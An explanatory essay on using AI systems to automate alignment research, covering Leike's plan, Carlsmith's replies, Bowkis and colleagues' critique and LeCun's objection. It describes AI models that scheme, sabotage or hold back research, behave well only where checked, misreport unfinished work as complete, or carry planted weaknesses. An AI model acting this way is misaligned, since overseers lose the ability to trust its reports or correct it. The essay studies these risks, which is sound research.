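# Using AI to do alignment research, and the objection that safety comes only through repeated correction

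## The proposal and the objection in outline

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Some researchers propose that AI systems should do a growing share of alignment research, because human effort may be too slow and too weak to align systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic in 2024, has argued for this since 2022. Others think the project misunderstands how machines become safe. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on deep learning, holds that reliability comes from repeatedly building a thing, finding out what goes wrong and correcting it.

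### Human feedback and its limit

The best-known way to align a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model produces an answer, a person judges whether it is good, and training makes answers like the approved ones more likely. Developers usually also train a second network, called a reward model, to predict these judgments so that people don't have to rate every answer. The method depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones.

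Suppose a model writes a long program with one subtle flaw, and the reviewer misses it and approves the program. Training then strengthens whatever produced the flaw, along with everything else. More feedback from the same reviewer won't help, because the reviewer will miss the same flaw next time. Training still runs smoothly and the scores still rise, but the scores now measure how good the work looks.

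In Filan's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike gave two reasons why he expected the method to fail for much stronger systems. It assumes that people understand in detail what the system is doing. And if the system amounts to millions of virtual researchers, nobody could read all their output, even if each piece were intelligible. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) described current alignment work as being "on easy mode" because people could still read and understand what models produced. Once they no longer could, he wrote, the work would feel like improving a score on a test that you can't look at and don't fully trust.

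### OpenAI's plan of July 2023

Leike had sketched a way around the limit in March 2022 on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He called it "a minimal viable product for alignment", meaning an AI system aligned and capable enough to speed up the alignment of more capable ones. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) lists three lines of work that his team at OpenAI was by then pursuing: training AI with human feedback, training it to assist human evaluation, and training it to do alignment research. OpenAI made the third its main focus in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). A new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to "iteratively align superintelligence", meaning AI much smarter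 than people.

An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and writes up alignment research with little human help. In the newsletter *AISN 14*, "iteratively" means that the first such researcher aligns a somewhat more capable system, which aligns a still more capable one, and so on. The usual name for this is bootstrapping. Leike wanted the first system to work out how to align the next version of itself, and did not expect it to tackle superintelligence directly.

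Scale was a large part of the attraction, since a laboratory that wants more AI researchers only has to buy more chips. Leike told Filan that he wanted AI to take over 99 or even 99.9% of the tasks. The last fraction matters because, if people keep a share *h* of the working time and the AI's part takes no time, output can grow at most 1/*h* times. The limit is tenfold if people keep a tenth of the work and a thousandfold if they keep a thousandth. The work that limits output will tend to be whatever nobody has managed to hand over to AI.

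The plan for aligning this first researcher had three parts.

- A scalable training method. Where people cannot evaluate a task, AI systems help them to evaluate it. The team would also study how models carry over what they learn on tasks people can supervise to tasks people can't.
- Validation. Automated searches look for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the network itself. Leike's condition was that developers should not train the model to pass these checks, so that a pass counts as independent evidence.
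- Stress tests. Researchers deliberately train misaligned models and see whether their methods catch them. Leike wanted harmless stand-in goals for this, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase, much as a firm might pay someone to slip past its guards and shake the manager's hand.

OpenAI gave itself four years, until mid-2027, to solve what it called the core technical challenges, and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. To count as a success, a solution would have to come with evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community. Leike planned to know within two years which techniques would align the automated researcher, and to have it mostly built within three, provided models were capable enough by then. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was not capable enough; his team had tried it on alignment research and found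 it of little use.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had resigned. Citing a half-dozen unnamed sources, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. So nobody tried the plan on the terms OpenAI had announced, and the team's end is poor evidence about whether the idea works. Work on the idea has continued. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe agents they built, largely at Anthropic, under the same name of automated alignment researcher.

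### Four degrees of AI help

"AI doing alignment research" can mean very different things, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another. It helps to sort them by what people still do themselves.

In the more modest versions of the proposal, an AI system criticises a piece of work and a person makes the final judgement. Leike's example is code review. People are bad at spotting bugs, but when a critic model points to a particular line and explains what is wrong with it, a programmer can often see at once that the complaint is right.

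An AI system can also run experiments that a person designed, by writing the code, launching the training runs and collecting the results. This was routine at Anthropic by the time of *Alignment is not solved*, in which Leike reports that the company's model, Claude, was writing almost all of the research code. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that such work involves small judgement calls throughout, even though it looks mechanical. An agent that probes a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to read an ambiguous transcript, and what to put in the write-up.

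An AI system goes further when it proposes methods. People choose the goal and how to measure progress, and the system comes up with ways to reach it. In work by Chen and colleagues, people picked ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and flattery, and the tests that measure them. AI agents then read the literature, devised training methods and tried them out on small models.

The furthest degree is setting research directions, which means deciding which questions matter, what to measure, and when the evidence is good enough. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute expect this to come late in the process. Agents would then invent whole lines of research and the metrics for them. They would also increasingly put together the overall safety assessment, which uses all the evidence to estimate how likely the next system is to be dangerously misaligned. People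 would have roughly the role of a funding body that reads reports from its grant holders.

A mistake does more harm the further along this scale it happens. A false alarm from a critic model wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, but if an agent picks a flawed metric, every later study that optimises for that metric will have the same flaw. Success at finding bugs is therefore only weak evidence that an AI system could safely steer a research programme.

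### Judging work that people cannot judge alone

Two families of methods address the limit on human judgement, and they go about it differently.

Scalable oversight covers methods, usually with AI assistance, for judging work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. Similarly, most house buyers can't assess a roof, so they hire a surveyor, who shows them a rotten beam in the attic. The buyer probably wouldn't have found the beam but can confirm the rot by pushing a screwdriver into the wood. The method depends on a fault being easier to confirm than to find. It also depends on the surveyor, who might overlook the beam or persuade a trusting buyer to worry about sound timber.

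Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a stronger model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels and outperforms the supervisor. For example, a manager with rusty French might correct a few sample letters to show a fluent new assistant what she wants, and get some of the corrections wrong. If the assistant works out that she wants good French, he can ignore her mistakes and write better letters than the manager could. He could instead conclude that she likes the mistakes, and reproduce them. In experiments, a small model plays the manager and a large one the assistant. Researchers report the share of the performance gap between the two that the training closes, which they call the performance gap recovered.

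Scalable oversight tries to improve the supervisor's judgement, whereas weak-to-strong generalisation leaves that judgement as flawed as it was and depends on what the stronger model learns from it.

How much anyone needs either method depends on the task. A crisp task has a clear test of success, such as whether a proof is valid or whether code for an experiment runs correctly. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, depends on judgement, and experts may disagree about the answer. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy. Nobody can write exact rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, but people do it reliably, so a developer can train a model on their answers without much worry.

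The problem is what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, those on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Adding reviewers tends to cancel out random errors, but if all reviewers lean the same way, it only makes everyone more confident in the mistake.

Much of the work of running an experiment is crisp, but setting research directions is almost entirely fuzzy. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because public tests for them already existed. Leike concedes that automated alignment research as a whole is a hard fuzzy task, and that his team made little progress on such tasks in 2025 despite working on them for much of the year. He argues that researchers can make large parts of the field measurable, and that a system that did only those parts would already multiply what people get done.

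### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun raised the objection when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, in TIME's interview *Yann LeCun* and in remarks quoted in a forum post, *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*. According to *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs and a professor at New York University. He argues that nobody solves a machine's safety ahead of time, and that AI will become reliable through long refinement, as cars and airliners did. He also argues that there is nothing definite to make safe until somebody has a halfway credible design for a superintelligent system.

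Both sides believe in iteration. OpenAI planned to align each generation of AI with the help of the last, and LeCun expects engineers to refine AI as they refined the jet engine. They disagree about what happens when something goes wrong. LeCun accepts that mistakes may hurt some people, as mistakes with cars and aircraft have, but denies that they could wipe out humanity. OpenAI assumed in its 2023 plan that a failure with a superintelligent system might leave nobody able to correct it. OpenAI's leaders later sounded more like LeCun. Kahn reports that when Leike resigned, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman responded by stressing "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing of the models under development.

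Other objections come from critics who share OpenAI's fear of superintelligence but doubt its remedy. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a commentary on the announcement, welcomes the money and the focus but sees no reason to think that the plan makes the hard parts of the problem easier. Bowkis and colleagues agree with LeCun that repeated correction has served most sciences well. They doubt that it will work for alignment, where an over-optimistic assessment could lead people to deploy a misaligned system before anyone notices the error.

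### What could settle the dispute

Argument can show what would have to be true for the proposal to work. Leike's case, for instance, relies on the premise that people find it easier to evaluate alignment research than to produce it. Argument can also show how much depends on that premise and where it might fail, but researchers have to measure how often it does fail.

The history of engineering shows how other technologies became reliable, how long that took, and what feedback the engineers had. It could disprove a sweeping claim from either side, such as that no complex machine ever became safe without a theory worked out beforehand. But it can't show whether a system smarter than its testers is enough like a jet engine for the same lesson to apply, because that depends on facts about AI.

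Controlled experiments can measure whether a kind of AI help makes people's judgements more accurate, or whether an agent's method reduces a failure. But they need a known right answer to score against, and Leike admitted to Filan that the tasks he cares about most don't have one. His workaround is to plant a flaw in a piece of work and see how often people find it with and without AI help. The results hold for the models and tasks tested, and any conclusion about stronger models or fuzzier tasks is an extrapolation. Bowkis and colleagues note that researchers can so far test their solutions reliably only on models weaker than people.

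The remaining evidence is the laboratories' reports of their own work, which show what happens when the newest systems do real research. Outsiders seldom get to see this. But the laboratories decide what to measure and what to publish, and they have products to sell. Leike himself said in 2023 that it is easy to convince yourself of things you have an incentive to believe, so outsiders should check the results. Two accounts of recent models show why such checks are needed. Leike reports that automated audits, in which one AI agent tries to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the result, found Anthropic's models much better aligned at the end of 2025 than in the spring. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that current models oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on harder tasks. Both accounts may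 be accurate, since an audit that looks for blackmail can easily miss a model that hands in half-finished work and says it is complete.

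## The argument for handing alignment research to AI

Leike's 2022 argument has three premises. The first is that a complete solution to alignment may be too hard for people to find. The second is that a system that speeds up alignment research is easier to build than an aligned superintelligence. The third is that alignment research is easier to judge than to produce, so people can use work they couldn't have done themselves. Critics have challenged all three, but most of the dispute is about the third.

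### A smaller target

Leike wrote that people can solve only a tiny fraction of all problems. He didn't rule out that they could find a once-and-for-all solution to alignment, but he said a plan shouldn't depend on it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), gives time pressure as another reason. AI systems may soon do much of the work of building more capable AI systems. If alignment still depends on a few people working at human speed, they may run out of time on a problem they could eventually have solved.

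Carlsmith also argues that if people could align a superintelligence on their own, they could do it with AI help too. Anyone able to build an aligned superintelligence could build an aligned AI researcher of human ability, since that is no harder, and the researcher could then help with the rest. People might even succeed this way where they would have failed alone. But this argument is only about what is possible. A team that uses AI has to rely on a system it may have misjudged, a risk that people working alone don't take.

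In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike wrote that the smaller system wouldn't need to know much biology or physics, and that developers could deliberately damage its knowledge of such subjects as a precaution. It also wouldn't need internet access, lasting memory or long-term goals of its own. It wouldn't have to report every flaw it knew of in a proposal, provided people had some other way to find them. It could cost more to run than a less aligned rival, because it wouldn't be competing in a market.

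Leike wrote that the system wouldn't need to run arbitrary code, which now looks wrong. The agents that Chen and colleagues built had to, and it's hard to see how an AI system could do experimental research otherwise. Such a system is still a more modest goal than an aligned superintelligence, but it looks more like a general-purpose agent than Leike expected.

Researchers at or close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation long pessimistic about alignment, deny that a safe halfway system exists. They say good alignment research takes the kind of flexible, goal-directed planning that makes an AI system dangerous. Leike replied that a theorem prover would speed up any alignment research that uses formal mathematics, and that a simple program can check its proofs. So some useful systems are safe, but the critics are worried about systems that choose research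 problems, which a theorem prover doesn't do.

Leike conceded that the smaller target is harder in one respect, because the system's research would shape the next generation of AI. A system seeking power over people could use that research to pursue it. People would have to check its work more closely than they check most AI output.

### The version of January 2026

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike restated the goal as building a model that is as good at alignment research as the field's own researchers, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. They could read and understand the model's work because it would be in their own field, so they would not have to tackle the problem of aligning a superintelligence directly. If people could work out how to align one, so could an AI researcher as good as they are.

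That "if" is hard to square with Leike's 2022 argument for using AI, which was that a solution might be beyond people. If it is, an AI of human ability would have to find one through the sheer volume of its work, or by helping to build a better researcher. In the second case, people would soon be reading the work of a system above their level, and Leike's assurance that they can follow it covers only the first system. He is open about this in Transformer's 2026 article *No, alignment isn’t solved*, where he, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research all regard the oversight of systems smarter than people as the hard part still to come. Greenblatt expects "lots of stuff" to break down once models are far above human level.

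Leike's attitude to trust has also changed. In 2022 he wrote that people would have to mistrust the system anyway and discard whatever they couldn't rigorously evaluate. By 2026 he wanted a system that deserved more trust than its makers. People need a good reviewer to discard bad work, but to trust an AI researcher they need to know something about the AI itself, which they may not learn from its papers.

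He also acknowledged that "research taste", the sense of which experiments are worth running, might be hard to automate because nobody knows how to evaluate it reliably. He suggested training models on examples of good taste, or letting them try many things and filtering the findings afterwards. He also suggested having them replicate the most interesting results many times. Filtering relies more on people's judgment. Replication catches flukes, but a reader of the post pointed out that it won't catch a mistake that every copy of the model makes.

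### Is research easier to judge than to produce?

Leike thinks judging is easier than producing in most fields. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to any problem in a large class called NP, but most computer scientists believe it can't always find one quickly. Football crowds can see who is playing well without being able to play. Shoppers compare phones they couldn't build, and companies can usually tell which employees are useful without redoing their work.

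He also gave counterexamples. It's easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a given squiggle is yours. People who buy nutritional supplements can't tell whether a pill contains what the label promises without laboratory equipment, so the market fills up with poor products.

In most of the favourable cases, something eventually shows whether the judge was right, such as a scoreboard or a phone that stops working. Leike called it an open question how much easier judging is than doing the work when there is no such feedback. For example, reviewers who fear that a program contains a hidden trap can't run it to see what happens, and they may find it easier to rewrite the program from scratch than to find the trap.

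For research itself, he relied on data from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimated that a paper takes its authors at least a thousand hours to produce and four reviewers about twelve hours in total to review. Yet when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept them. He put the agreement at 94% for papers chosen for talks or "spotlights".

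These percentages are less impressive than they sound. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment, which covered 882 papers from the 2021 conference. The committees accepted 22.7% of them on average. Two committees that accepted that share at random would disagree on about 35% of the papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773), and the real committees disagreed on 23%. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The disagreement falls to 16% if papers that the committees had marked as borderline count as agreements.

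The 94% agreement is high mostly because both committees passed over nearly all the papers. One committee picked 29 for talks or spotlights and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate that the committees did only 8% better than random choice. So Leike is right that twelve hours of reading can tell reviewers something about a thousand hours of work, but much less than he thought.

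Reviewers can also agree and be wrong. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked experts which of two competing ideas from published papers had scored better in experiments. On 45 pairs from research on language processing, panels of five experts were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. Individual experts sided with their panel's majority 75% of the time, roughly the level of agreement found among conference reviewers.

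Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search the literature. The trained model got 29 of the 45 pairs right, against 22 for the panels, and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Without this training, leading models of the time did no better than chance, even with the same search tool. The sample of 45 is small, and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair. They also had to judge ideas without seeing any results, which is harder than reviewing a finished paper.

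Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, show how much results can change reviewers' judgement of an idea. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either a human expert or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and each researcher spent about a hundred hours carrying it out. Reviewers who saw only the written ideas rated the AI ideas 6.0 out of ten for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.8. After the experiments, reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from gave the AI ideas 4.1 and the human ideas 4.8. The difference between the final scores is not statistically significant, but the difference in how far the AI and human scores fell is. Reviewers had overrated the AI ideas before testing, even though nobody had trained the model to fool them.

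### Proposals that fool the reviewer

When Leike published his argument in 2022, critics objected that a process that selects proposals for looking good to reviewers also selects proposals that fool them. Some argued that only a tiny fraction of all the ten-page documents that would impress a reviewer contain an idea that works, because being right is an additional and very demanding requirement. They concluded that a search for impressive documents will mostly find ones whose ideas don't work.

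Others answered that this argument would count equally against human research, because human authors also write to impress reviewers and the count is the same however skilled the reviewer is. That seems right about the counting, but the underlying worry remains. Human researchers mostly try to be correct, so the mistakes in their proposals are mostly honest. An AI system trained on reviewers' approval learns to win approval, and reviewers can't assume that it's trying to be correct.

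In a February 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike raised the objection that alignment research might not be easier to judge than to produce. He answered that if it weren't, there would be big problems anyway, because anyone who found a solution would be unable to convince others, and every developer would have to come up with the same idea independently. This shows that human researchers need the premise too, but it isn't evidence that the premise is true.

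Leike had given a more useful reply in the 2022 discussion, where he separated a strong form of the claim from a weak one. In the strong form, unaided people can tell good proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback would then be enough to align the first automated researcher. Leike thought the strong form was probably false. He was optimistic about the weak form, in which people with AI assistance are better at judging proposals than at producing them. He added that accepting a bad proposal matters much more than missing a good one, because a laboratory can make up for missed ideas by using more computing power.

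A constructed example shows why. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 alignment proposals, of which 10 are good.

| Reviewer | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | Share of accepted proposals that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: accepts 90% of good and 5% of bad proposals | 9 | 49.5 | about 15% |
| Strict: accepts 30% of good and 0.1% of bad proposals | 3 | about 1 | about 75% |
| Strict, after the AI system has learned what gets through: accepts 30% of good and 2% of bad proposals | 3 | 19.8 | about 13% |

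In a batch of 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are good, the lenient reviewer misses only one good idea. But it wrongly accepts 5% of the 990 bad proposals, or about 50. The strict reviewer rejects seven of the ten good ideas. A laboratory can make up for this by generating about three times as many proposals, but a quarter of those the reviewer accepts will still be bad. For 99% of the accepted proposals to be good, the reviewer could accept only about one in every 33,000 bad proposals.

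In the last row, the reviewer is as strict as before, but training on the reviewer's verdicts has taught the AI system which kinds of bad proposal get through. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for alignment research. Even if the weak claim is true and judging is easier than producing, the rate of wrong acceptances could still be far too high.

Leike would keep it low by building up assistance in levels. People first train an assistant on tasks they can judge alone, such as pointing out bugs. The assistant then helps them judge harder work, which lets them train a better assistant. In the 2023 talk, he said the second level would already be very valuable. It would yield all the alignment research that has no flaws people could confirm once shown them. But it is hard to know which level a task belongs to. An AI system that understood this better than its supervisors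 could behave well on the tasks they can check and do as it liked on the others.

Leike would discard work that people can't evaluate even with an AI assistant's help. Suppose an AI system writes code that relies on its hunch that some large number is prime, but can't give any evidence for it. A second system points out the gap, and people reject the code even though the hunch may be correct. They lose some efficiency but stay safe. This works as long as somebody notices that evidence is missing. But Leike also described a way to plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training. A reviewer who had never heard of this would see nothing wrong with the code.

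### Judging the researcher, and starting with what can be tested

Carlsmith distinguishes between output-focused and process-focused evaluation. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow the physics, which is output-focused, or look into who wrote and reviewed it, which is process-focused. Most real judgements mix the two. A detective may believe an alibi because it is detailed and consistent, but only by assuming that the suspect couldn't invent such a good story. The same alibi would be weaker evidence if the suspect were much cleverer.

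This explains why people can review a colleague's paper fairly well but struggle with an AI system's. They usually have good reason to believe that the colleague is trying to do good research. Carlsmith suggests two ways to get similar evidence about AI systems. The first is to study how a model's behaviour carries over from easier tasks to harder ones. For example, researchers who can mark physics problems of difficulty one and two, but not three, could train a model on the first level and see whether it does honest work on the second. The second is to look inside the model for signs of what it is trying to do. Scheming, in which a model strategically pursues a hidden objective, would badly undermine the first method, because a schemer could behave well at every level people can mark.

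How much people have to rely on such evidence depends on the kind of research. Some research aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on tests. Carlsmith thinks that much alignment research resembles ordinary science, where experiments can refute an idea's predictions, and that people have a good record of judging such work. People are also fairly reliable at checking proofs in formal mathematics. Carlsmith worries most about what he calls conceptual research, which reviewers can judge only by thinking and arguing, without experiments or proofs. It includes theories of agency and overall safety strategies. Einstein's relativity isn't conceptual in this sense, because people could test it. Leike wrote in 2022 that alignment researchers largely disagreed about whether any given conceptual piece was real progress.

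Carlsmith therefore proposes to automate the empirical and formal work first and use it to find better ways of judging conceptual work. AI researchers could run thousands of experiments on oversight methods. For example, they could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities can reach those results by working with the model. They could also extend Leike's test with planted flaws to philosophical arguments, or ask a model to forecast events that happened after its training data ends. Carlsmith says the plan isn't circular, since people don't need to do much conceptual research to build an AI system that can do it, just as they don't need to do much physics to build one that can do physics.

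This improves on the claim that judging is easier than producing, because it identifies where to begin and fits the results of Si and colleagues, whose reviewers judged differently once they had experiments to look at. The weak point is the step from testable to untestable work. Carlsmith admits that the experiments are hardest to run in the fields most like conceptual alignment research, because few answers there are known or agreed. He also admits that some conceptual judgement can't wait, because somebody has to make the overall safety assessment before a laboratory relies on its first automated researcher. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can do this without much help, and a good part of his case depends on that.

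Scheming makes AI research harder to evaluate. Scientists have a good record of judging one another's work, but in fields where hardly anyone was sabotaging experiments on purpose. A schemer might also hold back its best ideas, and a reviewer can't detect that by reading the ideas it shares. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that the first AIs capable of doing this research won't be schemers, and that people may be able to detect and prevent scheming if it does arise. If neither happens, people could still try to get useful research from schemers under tight restrictions. He calls this scary, says it should prompt people to look for another plan, and would limit it as far as possible to work that people can check thoroughly.

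### Incentives and pace

Other critics say that a company planning to have AI solve alignment has conceded that the problem is too hard for people. In their view, the company doesn't know how hard the problem is, plans to use an untried method, and could cause a catastrophe if it fails. Carlsmith replies that everyone already expects AI systems to take over more and more of the rest of AI research, rather than people designing a superintelligence by hand, so it's natural to ask for the same in alignment.

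That is a fair answer to anyone who would have people do the work alone on the same schedule. The critics, however, are mostly comparing the plan with not building superintelligence until somebody understands how to do it safely. Carlsmith considers this alternative too, discussing long global pauses and a fast programme to emulate human brains on computers, which would provide quick researchers with human values. He thinks it unwise to count on either. So the two sides disagree partly about politics, specifically about whether the world could hold back for long enough.

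A second worry is that companies won't spend their AI labour on alignment. Critics point out that only a small minority of the human researchers these companies already employ work on it. A company with rivals a few months behind will have the same reasons to press on when its researchers are AIs. Leike argued in 2022 that automation would make it easier to shift effort to alignment, because a company could reassign chips instead of finding more talented people or asking colleagues to stop work that excites them. He also argued that every developer wants its AI to be aligned with its own wishes. Kahn reported that OpenAI failed to give Leike's team the computing power it had promised, which is evidence against his argument.

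Another reply doesn't require companies to change their priorities. If a company keeps 5% of its research effort on alignment, its alignment work will grow as AI labour multiplies. This helps only if the labour grows at least as fast as alignment gets harder, and nobody has a good estimate of either rate.

Leike himself said in 2022 that a main drawback of the plan was its effect on the pace of AI progress. Most of his team's daily work was ordinary machine learning, such as looking at data, writing code and training models. An AI system that could do this work could also make AI more capable. It might be better at such capabilities research than at alignment research, because capabilities research has more clear metrics to improve and its mistakes do less harm. Carlsmith notes that researchers can try again after a failed training run, but may not get a second chance after an error in the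 case for a system's safety.

Leike answered that companies will automate machine learning research whether or not alignment researchers join in. He suggested using AI labour on the tasks that help alignment most, and thought that choosing better projects could by itself make alignment work much more effective. But he also said that choosing projects was probably the part of the work he would least like to entrust to models whose alignment was in doubt. The help that would favour alignment over capabilities is therefore some of the hardest to check.

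Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that bad evaluation also slows capabilities research. Models that cheat on coding tests or flatter users are a commercial problem, so companies will pay to fix them, and the fixes may carry over to alignment. Many alignment experiments also need less computing power than capabilities experiments, so a given amount of AI labour might speed them up more. This advantage could vanish if the earliest and most expensive stage of training produces schemers, since researchers would then have to repeat that stage many times to learn how to prevent scheming. Companies might also solve the evaluation problem only when AI progress is so fast that little time remains to use the solution. For this reason, Carlsmith still wants developers to be able to slow down, even if they succeed in automating alignment research.

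## The argument that AI-produced research could mislead without intent

Carlsmith's plan depends on people making a sound overall safety assessment before they rely on their first automated researcher. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such an assessment could be convincing but badly wrong even if no AI system is scheming. Their definition of scheming excludes a model that occasionally cheats on tests with no larger plan, so their argument also covers that model's errors.

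### Each agent helps to assess the next

Bowkis and colleagues model bootstrapping as a series of agents. People and many copies of Agent N work out how to align the more capable Agent N+1. They then combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment, which here estimates the probability that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. The hope is that each step is small enough for the current agent to do the research needed to align the next agent.

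An assessment may be a formal safety case, a risk report or just one person's judgement. The developer wants it to show a low risk and to be calibrated, meaning that if assessors gave many systems a 1% risk of scheming, about 1% of them would turn out to be schemers. Calibration is much harder to check than whether the stated risk is low, because there are few systems to count and no simple way to find out which of them scheme. If the new agent will also do research, the assessors also have to estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the next agent.

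The plan can fail because Agent 0 is already a schemer and sabotages the work. It can also fail because nobody finds a way to align the next system, but then the researchers know they have failed and can stop. Bowkis and colleagues focus on a third case, in which the researchers believe they have succeeded and are wrong.

### Inferring alignment from proxies

A developer can find out whether a model can write code by asking it for some, but nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers therefore measure proxies. They give models honesty tests, look for warning signs in their internal activity, and study "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a flaw. They then have to decide what the results imply about the model they are worried about.

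Suppose a model answers 98% of the questions on an honesty test truthfully. The score is exact, but the developer can't infer from it whether, after a week of unobserved work, the model would admit that its own experiment had failed. Someone has to judge how similar the two situations are, and Bowkis and colleagues think people make systematic mistakes in such judgements. A reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that developers can ultimately use revenue to check whether capabilities work has succeeded, but have to rely on human judgement alone for alignment work.

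Carlsmith is encouraged by scientists' record of judging one another's work, but Bowkis and colleagues are less so. Despite a lack of evidence, most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory forced them to give it up. On this view, science progressed because later work corrected bad judgements, and it has progressed less reliably in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. They argue that alignment can't safely wait for such corrections.

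Someone also has to direct the research as a whole and decide whether it covers enough questions, because checking each study for errors doesn't show which studies are missing.

### Combining evidence that shares its errors

Even if every paper is sound, the assessors can go wrong when they combine them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N has written ten papers, each with evidence that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. All ten assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers may be misleading, and assessors who treated them as independent evidence will be far too confident.

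A constructed example shows how large the effect can be. The assessors start at even odds that the model is scheming, and ten studies all come out favourable. Each study was certain to come out favourable if the model isn't scheming, and had a 50% chance of doing so if it is.

If the studies are independent, a scheming model gets ten favourable results with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. A model that isn't scheming is certain to get them. The odds against scheming are therefore 1,024 to 1, and the probability that the model schemes is about 0.1%.

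Now suppose that all ten studies rest on one assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, every study comes out favourable whether or not the model schemes. A scheming model can then get ten favourable results because the assumption is false (probability 0.2) or because the assumption is true and all ten results were favourable by chance (0.8 × 1/1,024). These add up to about 0.201, so the probability that the model schemes is 0.201/1.201, or about 17%.

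| Favourable studies | Probability of scheming if the studies are independent | Probability of scheming if all rest on the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 100 | practically zero | 17% |

With the shared assumption, the probability can't fall below one in six, however many studies the agents add. Nearly all of the difference between the two cases arises because the studies fail together. A schemer passes any single study 60% of the time in the second case, against 50% in the first, but ten independent studies with a 60% pass rate would still bring the probability down to 0.6%.

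The ten good results should also make the assessors more suspicious of the assumption. The probability that it is false rises from 20% to 33%, because ten good results are more likely if it is false. More studies of the same kind won't help with this, but studies that rest on a different assumption will. If five of the ten studies rested instead on a second assumption, just as doubtful but for unrelated reasons, the probability of scheming would fall to about 5%.

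The numbers are invented. Real assessors wouldn't know that the assumption had a 20% chance of being false, and they might not know that the studies shared it. Bowkis and colleagues trace shared errors to the agents' common weights and training, the human reviewers' common biases, and the field's methods and concepts. It is easy to spot that two papers use the same technique, but some dependencies don't show up when papers are compared in pairs. For example, if you toss two coins and note whether they match, knowing one of the three results doesn't help you predict either of the others, but you can work out any one of them from the other two.

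Dependencies can also appear suddenly. For example, some papers might assume that a model can't manipulate its own training, and they would all fail together if Agent N+1 learned to do so. A reader of the summary that Bowkis and colleagues posted online compared this with the formulas that banks used to price bundles of loans before 2008. Analysts had used data from a period when house prices only rose to estimate how loan losses moved together. The reader argued that a better way of combining the data probably wouldn't have caught the problem, because nobody using the formulas had a reason to question where the data came from.

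Assessors could instead rely on a few decisive studies, but if an agent picks those studies from thousands, the assessors have to trust its judgement about which ones matter. Bowkis and colleagues also mention Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams that map how pieces of evidence depend on one another, but these can only include the dependencies that somebody has thought of.

### Why the errors may be harder to find than human ones

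Human research has all these problems too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why they may be worse when AI agents do the work.

Critics of Leike's 2022 argument object that training on reviewers' approval also selects for errors that fool the reviewers, and does so more thoroughly than a career in research does. If an agent makes 100 kinds of error and reviewers can recognise 80 of them, training removes those 80 and leaves the 20 they can't recognise.

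Agents also make mistakes that a person wouldn't, so reviewers may not look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Anyone who noticed the name could fix it. An agent could also give away the test through its writing style, because models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, and a human reviewer wouldn't think to check for this.

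When reviewers have more papers to read, they also have less time for each, and the papers can depend on one another in more ways. Ten papers make 45 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500.

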